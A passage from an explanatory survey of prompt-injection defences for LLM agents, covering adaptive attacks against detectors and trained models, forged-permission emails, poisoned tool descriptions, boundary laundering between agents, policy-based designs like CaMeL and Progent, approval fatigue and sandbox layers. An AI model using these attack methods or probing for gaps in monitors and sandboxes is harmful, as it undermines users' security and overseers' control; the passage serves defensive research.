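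Some defences check whether the user's request accounts for what the agent is about to do. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the material rather than the user's request, so MELON flags it.

CausalArmor estimates how much the user's request and each piece of untrusted text influence a proposed action by removing each in turn and measuring how much less likely the action becomes. The action looks suspicious if the untrusted text supports it more than the request does. AttriGuard replays the step with the influence of outside text weakened and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call.

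The extra runs take time and money. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that some that monitor an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. Defences that only process text were cheaper but failed against sophisticated attacks. None of the eight combined strong security, clear explanations, high utility and speed.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

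Early in 2025, Qiusi Zhan, Daniel Kang and colleagues used adaptive attacks on eight published defences against indirect injection. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). In October, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, in which a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defences. Ten were designed to stop prompt injections and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks.

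All the attacks repeated the same loop. They proposed some text, scored how well it worked, and used the best candidates to write the next ones. For most of the agent tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidates. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the defended agent's response, and the search kept candidates that were strong and varied. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. When the defence included a detector, the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score.

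Against other defences, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which updated the attacking model itself after each batch of attempts. Against RPO, they also tried a method that calculates which changes to individual tokens would help the attack. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

The table shows the results of the search attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The agent's model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every column except the last.

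| Defence | Utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
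| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Like spotlighting, it barely affected utility, but it did little to stop an adaptive attack on Gemini. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own, so repeating the user's request did not help. One limitation of the spotlighting result is that Nasr and colleagues describe the version they tested as based on delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against using.

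The trained models did no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training did help.

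DataSentinel also failed. The attacker passed its secret-key test every time and made the protected model do a different task from the one the user had set, with over 80% accuracy. The search succeeded against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about the defence. When it had a full description of MELON, it found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the rate rose to 95%. Jailbreak attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

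Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the search attempted only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the search. Still, the results mean that a defence that survives an automated attack may fail against a person.

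These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing Priya would lack, such as hundreds of practice runs and, in some tests, the detector's score. Nasr and colleagues chose a powerful attacker to find out whether the defences were sound, rather than how often criminals would beat them. Even so, the median successful search took only 14 attempts against Gemini with spotlighting, and 46 against PIGuard, the most resistant detector.

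Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Retests in 2026

Some developers of new defences have since adopted tougher tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes a defence in which the model reasons about whether an action serves the user's task. The evaluation used six automated adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases, chosen to favour those in which the agent was already vulnerable.

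In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Across nine defence setups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers before the user saw them, held up, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this task because code can search an answer for a known secret. Filtering is harder for Priya's assistant, because the same sales figures may be fine in one email and a leak in another.

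*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind group built a new test and a stronger attacker to find out whether the models had become robust or the attacks had become outdated.

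The test has 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make an unrelated but harmless tool call. For example, a user is booking a tutoring session, and the injection is meant to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. If the goal were harmful, a model might refuse because it recognised the harm, even if it hadn't noticed that the instruction came from the wrong source. Using harmless goals rules out such refusals. An attack counts as successful only if the model's next call uses the tool the attacker wanted and gets almost every detail right.

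The attacker is a team of 16 agents working in pairs. They start with different strategies, share notes and can see which attempts have scored best. The team gets up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the attack success rates when all 16 agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model in the test.

| Target model | Success within 150 attempts | Success within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
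| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was far more resistant than the others, but its score depended on the attacker. When the three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, none succeeded in any scenario within 150 attempts. A developer who tested Argon only against those models could have concluded that the problem was solved. The better attackers abandoned weak strategies sooner and were better at making the unwanted call look like a step in the user's task.

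Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate protections that Google places around its models, so the table does not show how often attacks on Google's products would succeed. They left those protections on in a smaller test with 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In that test, a team of agents based on GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios, with 25 attempts per scenario, and an existing open-source attack tool beat it in two. The attacker, the goals and the number of attempts all differed from the main test, so the low number of successes cannot be attributed to the protections alone.

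Training methods are also moving towards what Nasr and colleagues recommended. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a 2026 method in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, so the defender keeps facing new attacks. They conclude that developers should not rely on training alone.

### False alarms

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the Protect AI detector and PIGuard each blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini's utility fell from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely reduced utility but stopped few of the attacks.

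Defences that measure influence have a more specific problem, because strong influence can be legitimate. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool has strongly influenced a payment the user authorised. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences can distinguish this case from an attack that redirects the payment to someone else.

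One study used 24 matched cases to test a score like CausalArmor's, reconstructed from its published description because the code was not available. Each case kept the user's authorisation and the final action the same, and moved only one necessary detail, such as the account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. In all 24 cases, moving the detail made the legitimate action look more like an attack.

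Unauthorised actions, such as paying the wrong person, still scored worse overall. But on average, moving the detail changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did. A threshold that flagged no legitimate actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

Ahad and colleagues found a similar trade-off in AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to the text that influenced an action. Turning it on reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also reduced utility from 60% to 28%.

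AttriGuard's results were mixed. It lets a call through automatically if the call survives the replay, and sends other calls to a stricter check. In the matched cases, 57.5% of unauthorised calls went through automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But when Ahad and colleagues let agents complete 14 tasks in which outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The studies are small, and the matched cases were built to be difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common false alarms are in everyday use.

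### When the agent cannot check what it reads

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better detection of instructions will never completely solve prompt injection, because whether an action is legitimate depends on facts outside the text. Suppose Priya's assistant reads an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the head of her department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if the approval is real, but an attacker could send an identically worded email when no approval was given.

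They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can lie about any of these, including the conditions, as with the false approval in the refund email.

To test detectors on such lies, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, only one email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The detectors were given only the emails, which contained no evidence of whether the user had really given permission, so a better detector with the same input might not score much higher.

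They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise such emails to attack an assistant based on the same model. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of scenarios and the revised ones in 96.7%, most often by including forged evidence that the user had agreed. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

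Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof. Take two situations that look exactly the same to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, an action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is wrong. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking the legitimate action is 1 − p. The two always add up to 1:

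p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. An agent that never acts in such situations is safe from the attack but always blocks the legitimate request.

The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, but does not show that every agent will face one, or how often. If the assistant can look up the approval in a company system, or ask Priya, the two situations no longer look the same and the result does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect, but have not proved, that ambiguous cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent any kind of claim and each check covers only some kinds.

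Clearer instructions also help in some cases. Another experiment, which involved no attacker, used an email thread that combined a request the assistant was allowed to handle with one that required an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases, and the older GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

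### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on a narrower class of defences. They consider a wrapper, meaning software that rewrites a prompt before the model reads it, and show that a wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
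- It is complete, so that the model's output is always safe.

A simple case shows why. Suppose all possible prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, a prompt's position is its harm score, and only scores below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49 and 0.4999. If it is continuous, it must then leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged too. That prompt is not safe, so the wrapper is incomplete.

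The general proof works the same way. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, τ the safety limit and D(x) the rewritten prompt. The wrapper leaves every prompt with f(x) < τ unchanged, and by continuity the same is true of prompts on the edge of this safe region. The edge must exist if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Some prompt z on the edge therefore has f(z) = τ and D(z) = z.

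This result guarantees only a borderline failure, which may be harmless. A stronger theorem shows that some clearly unsafe prompts will also get through, but only if harm rises steeply enough at the borderline compared with the wrapper's ability to reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues verified the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

The theorem does not cover training, changes to a model's design, output filters, human review or wrappers that make abrupt changes. In the example, an abrupt wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 alone and send everything else to 0, which would be both complete and harmless to safe prompts. A detector that blocks text above a threshold is abrupt in this way. Bhatt and colleagues list input classifiers among the defences that motivated their work, but exclude discrete classifiers from the theorem's scope.

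Their own experiment illustrates the exception. They mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to different kinds of prompt and found that 66 of the 82 points were unsafe. The number of unsafe points fell to zero as they allowed an abrupt wrapper to move prompts further across the map.

Real prompts are also made of separate tokens rather than points on a continuous line. Bhatt and colleagues prove another version of the result for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that is complete and preserves utility must turn at least two prompts into the same one. This restriction is mild, since replacing an attack with harmless text already does this. But it means that software looking for evidence of attacks has to read the prompt before the wrapper changes it.

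## Defences that limit what a deceived agent can do

Priya's assistant leaked the sales figures because the model that read the outsider's email also chose the next tool call, and the surrounding software ran whatever call the model chose. Training and detectors are meant to improve the model's choice. The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and to have ordinary software block the harmful call.

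Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a damaging action. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so they look for narrower agents that can.

### Separating planning from reading

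*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the privileged model's calls and stores the results.

If Priya asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller saves the email as a variable, VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model sends a command to summarise VAR1, the controller passes the email to the quarantined model, saves the summary as VAR2 and displays it to Priya. If the email contains an instruction to forward the sales figures, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has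 no ability to send them.

The quarantined model's answers cannot go back to the privileged model as free text, because they could carry the injection. Willison makes an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list, such as a set of email categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and awkward to use, and it would fail if a single programming mistake let untrusted text reach the privileged model or if a user pasted in text from an attacker.

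Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model can write a correct plan without seeing the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker even though it follows the correct plan.

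### CaMeL, step by step

The same researchers designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

CaMeL starts with the user's request and nothing else. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the request about Bob, a simplified version might look like this:

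```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line, calling the quarantined model whenever the program needs information from untrusted text. The quarantined model can return a wrong answer, but it cannot add a line to the program.

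The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The researchers call these labels capabilities. A value computed from another value inherits that value's history, so the interpreter can trace the address to the meeting notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, a policy might let the assistant send email only to addresses that the user typed or has already approved. If an attacker has planted an address in the notes, the interpreter finds that it came from a file other people can edit and is not on the approved list, so it stops the call or asks the user first. The check depends on the address's origin, so the wording of the planted text does not affect it.

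Bob's real address would trigger the same question if the user had never approved it. The reader labels cover a different attack, in which an injection in the notes makes the quarantined model name a confidential file. A policy can block sending that file to Bob if he is not one of its permitted readers.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

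The CaMeL researchers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of answering questions. The researchers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak information without sending it directly. In one, the attacker makes the program stop with an error, and an outside observer can infer private information from whether the later steps ran.

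### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's approach, which they call code-then-execute, among six designs that limit what untrusted text can do:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through the results |
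| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the text of an email that was already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own file |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text | Change a value that the planning model uses without seeing it |
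| Code-then-execute | The model writes the plan as a program | Change the content that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action, but not the final reply |

Context minimisation targets direct injection. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the request, along with the added text, before the model writes its reply.

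The patterns differ in how much usefulness they give up for security. A customer service bot that can only link to the last order or to one of two settings pages is very hard to misuse, but it can't do anything else. Map-reduce suits an agent that collects invoices from a folder and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be classified as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice.

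### Tracking where data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. Information-flow control is an established security method that labels data and restricts where each kind may go. In FIDES, integrity labels record whether data came from a trusted source, and confidentiality labels record who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each type.

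An ordinary agent with such labels soon becomes useless. Once it reads an outsider's email, its whole context is untrusted, and the policy blocks every later action that could do harm. FIDES hides untrusted values in variables to keep the context trusted. If the agent needs information about a hidden value, a quarantined model can return a restricted answer, such as true or false.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, while FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none, so FIDES's other mechanisms serve to recover some of the utility lost to the checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

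| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Share of tasks whose steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Average utility across the four environments was 84% for the ordinary agent and 50% for FIDES. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In the travel environment, GPT-4o often had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

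The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data would not know which fields future attacks will use, and a policy check cannot stop an attack that arrives through a field wrongly marked as trusted.

### Permissions that change with the task

Permission systems leave the agent's usual loop in place and check each tool call against a list of rules. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can restrict the details of the call. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a particular person. Software blocks any call that no rule allows.

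A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. But the agent may need more permissions later. In one example, the user asks it to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read mail and post to Slack.

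The rule-writing model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements, compares the new rules with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. If a planted instruction persuades the rule-writing model to allow emails to an attacker, the solver detects the expansion whatever reason the model gave for it.

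In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility stayed about the same on both. Shi, He and colleagues obtained these figures with every expansion approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not apply, and the low rates depended on how well the model wrote the rules. Keeping the first set of rules throughout gave an AgentDojo rate of 2.5%, and having a person review the rules and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

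Another group's results on ASB were less favourable to Progent. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a competing system that also updates its rules during a task, and reports attack success rates of 15.8% for Progent and 4.8% for DRIFT.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies Progent's rules as its weak point. The software enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Letting a model write them creates another opening for attack, because the model sees tool results when it updates the rules.

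Attackers can also target the tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) observes that most of these defences assume every tool works as described. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the descriptions of about 40% of AgentDojo's tools, choosing ones that agents rarely used. The poisoned descriptions told the agent to call a more sensitive tool, such as one that sends money. Progent and DRIFT reduced the attack's success rate but left it relatively high, partly because the attack also misled the models that wrote their rules.

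A list of allowed tools also does not stop an attacker who wants the agent to use the right tool with the wrong details. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to pay a named bill while a message from another source supplies a different account number. The agent has to call the payment tool either way, so ToolFence checks whether the account number came from the bill the user named. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, it reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0% and utility by 2 percentage points. On a subset of tasks, agents took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. The check would not catch a false account number in the bill itself.

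### The Rule of Two

A developer can also reduce the danger by limiting each agent's access. In June 2025, Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

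- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should run only with supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

Priya's assistant has all three. Her company could let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to her private data, or let it send mail only to approved addresses. Any one of these would have stopped the theft of the sales figures. An agent can also switch between permitted combinations. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

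The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it is not a tested system, and Meta reports no attack success rate or utility for it. Meta warns that an agent following the rule can still give the user false information from a poisoned page, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without thinking.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Planning in advance is a problem for context-dependent tasks, where the right steps depend on what the agent reads. If an agent has to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to a calendar, it cannot determine whether it will need the calendar until it has read the emails.

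A plan can include steps both for when there is a meeting request and for when there isn't. In Costa and colleagues' design, a quarantined model checks whether there is one, and the agent sees only a true or false answer. An attacker can make that answer wrong but cannot fit new instructions into it. This works when the designer can list the possible next steps, but not for a to-do list that could contain any task.

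*AgentDyn* (2026) tests ten defences on more open-ended tasks, in which agents often have to respond to what they find. Every defence did poorly on this benchmark, and *DRIFT* reports that CaMeL completed no tasks. Scores were low partly because agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example before using a one-time code from an email, which counted against their utility.

The results are better for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a capable model can often plan such tasks in a single attempt by anticipating what might appear on the screen. The model does worse when the request leaves out the starting conditions, because the plan must then cover many more possibilities. The paper suggests that existing benchmarks require less real-time adjustment than researchers had thought, so success on them may not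 extend to everyday computer use.

ToolFence lets an isolated model add a permission when a task takes an unexpected turn. This makes the agent more flexible, but its security again depends on a model's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be secured.

### Harm inside permitted actions

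A correct sequence of tool calls can still carry false content. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a plan can fix the tool and the recipient. But as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, text planted in the calendar can change the body of the email. The boss might receive a false meeting time, or a message the user would never have written.

CaMeL and FIDES can block some of these cases with a policy that rejects untrusted content as well as untrusted recipients, but an agent under that policy could not email anyone a summary of outside messages. Progent is similarly limited because an attacker can persuade a shopping agent to prefer one product over another while the agent does only what the user permitted. None of these systems protects a user who asks for a summary and acts on false information in it.

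Dividing the work between agents can create another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each based on GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another sent notifications, and a coordinator gave them their tasks. Text planted in the database reached the coordinator as a hidden value, so it could not change the coordinator's plan. But the coordinator included that value in its request to the notification agent.

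The notification agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. Its planning model read the planted text and added an email to an outsider. CaMeL had worked as designed in each agent, but the text lost its untrusted label when it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo extended to have several agents working together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering is possible but was rare among the benchmark's attacks, not all of which were designed to exploit it. Multi-CaMeL reduced utility, though only modestly for the strongest models.

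### Were the tests too easy?

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that researchers were repeating an earlier mistake by judging systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent on benchmarks of fixed attacks. Detectors and trained models had also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive ones. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools that use the same type of defence as these systems, so they were questioning the evidence for their own approach.

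They accept the reasoning behind these systems and trace it to a 1977 security model by K. J. Biba. Biba's model ranks programs and data by trustworthiness to protect data from improper changes. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, and a program cannot change anything ranked above its own level. If Priya's assistant read an outsider's email, its level would drop and it could no longer send company files. FIDES follows this scheme closely, while Progent approximates it with rules about tool calls.

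The comparison also shows where an attacker might get in. Someone has to decide at the start how trustworthy each piece of data is, and existing systems mostly assume that everything the user types is safe. Biba's rules protect only against improper changes, so preventing leaks requires separate confidentiality rules, which Narisetty and colleagues consider a weaker part of most of these systems.

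Their abstract says all these defences have been validated only on fixed benchmarks, but the paper itself makes the narrower claim that no independent, standard test applies several kinds of adaptive attack to all of them. Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their rule-writing model and found success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small test of this kind. They used Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

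| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also wrote the attack by hand, without the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used. The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the attacks failed there even without a defence.

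Protection also had larger drawbacks than in the original tests. Average utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The same small model wrote the rules, so a stronger one might have done better.

These defences have one advantage over detectors, which an attacker can beat just by finding wording they miss. Under a correct policy, the attacker has to achieve the goal through actions that the policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack designed to do that, and they name it as the next experiment.

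### Asking a person

Most of these systems rely on a person when the software cannot decide. CaMeL can ask the user about an unfamiliar address, Progent can ask about expanding an agent's permissions, and Meta's rule calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties. Willison predicted in 2023 that this would not work well, because users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible.

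Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them.

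In a more direct test, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own feature. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands at a much higher rate, they would still approve many of them, and the decline during a session fits Willison's prediction.

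Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a second model to approve or block actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The second model receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, but can still influence what the agent proposes.

In a separate test, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approving model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

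An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against prompt injection in July 2026. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested. The average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test shows little about how much protection the approving model adds. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model rather than on auto mode.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger than a single command. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may have wanted a different approach, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan. But it suggests that a system like Progent, which needs approval for only a small share of its updates, is more likely to get a considered answer than one that asks about every command.

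## How sandboxes confine agents and where they break

Once someone approves an agent's command, the sandbox determines what that command can reach. Most sandboxes combine several layers, each of which blocks some kinds of access. Each layer depends on other software working correctly, so an agent that finds a fault in that software may get past the layer.

### The layers of a sandbox

| Layer | What it stops | What it depends on |
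|---|---|---|
| Process limits | A program changing files outside its permitted folders | The operating system's kernel, and the program that switches the limits on |
| Container | A program reaching the host's files or other programs | The kernel it shares with the host, and correct settings |
| Virtual machine | Code reaching the host after taking over the kernel inside | The software that simulates the hardware, and the host's kernel |
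| Outbound network rules | Connections to unapproved addresses | The program that checks connections, and every approved service |
| Credentials kept outside | Theft of passwords and keys | The program that holds them and uses them for the agent |
| Limits on shared services | Use of a permitted service's more dangerous functions | The service's own code and permission checks |

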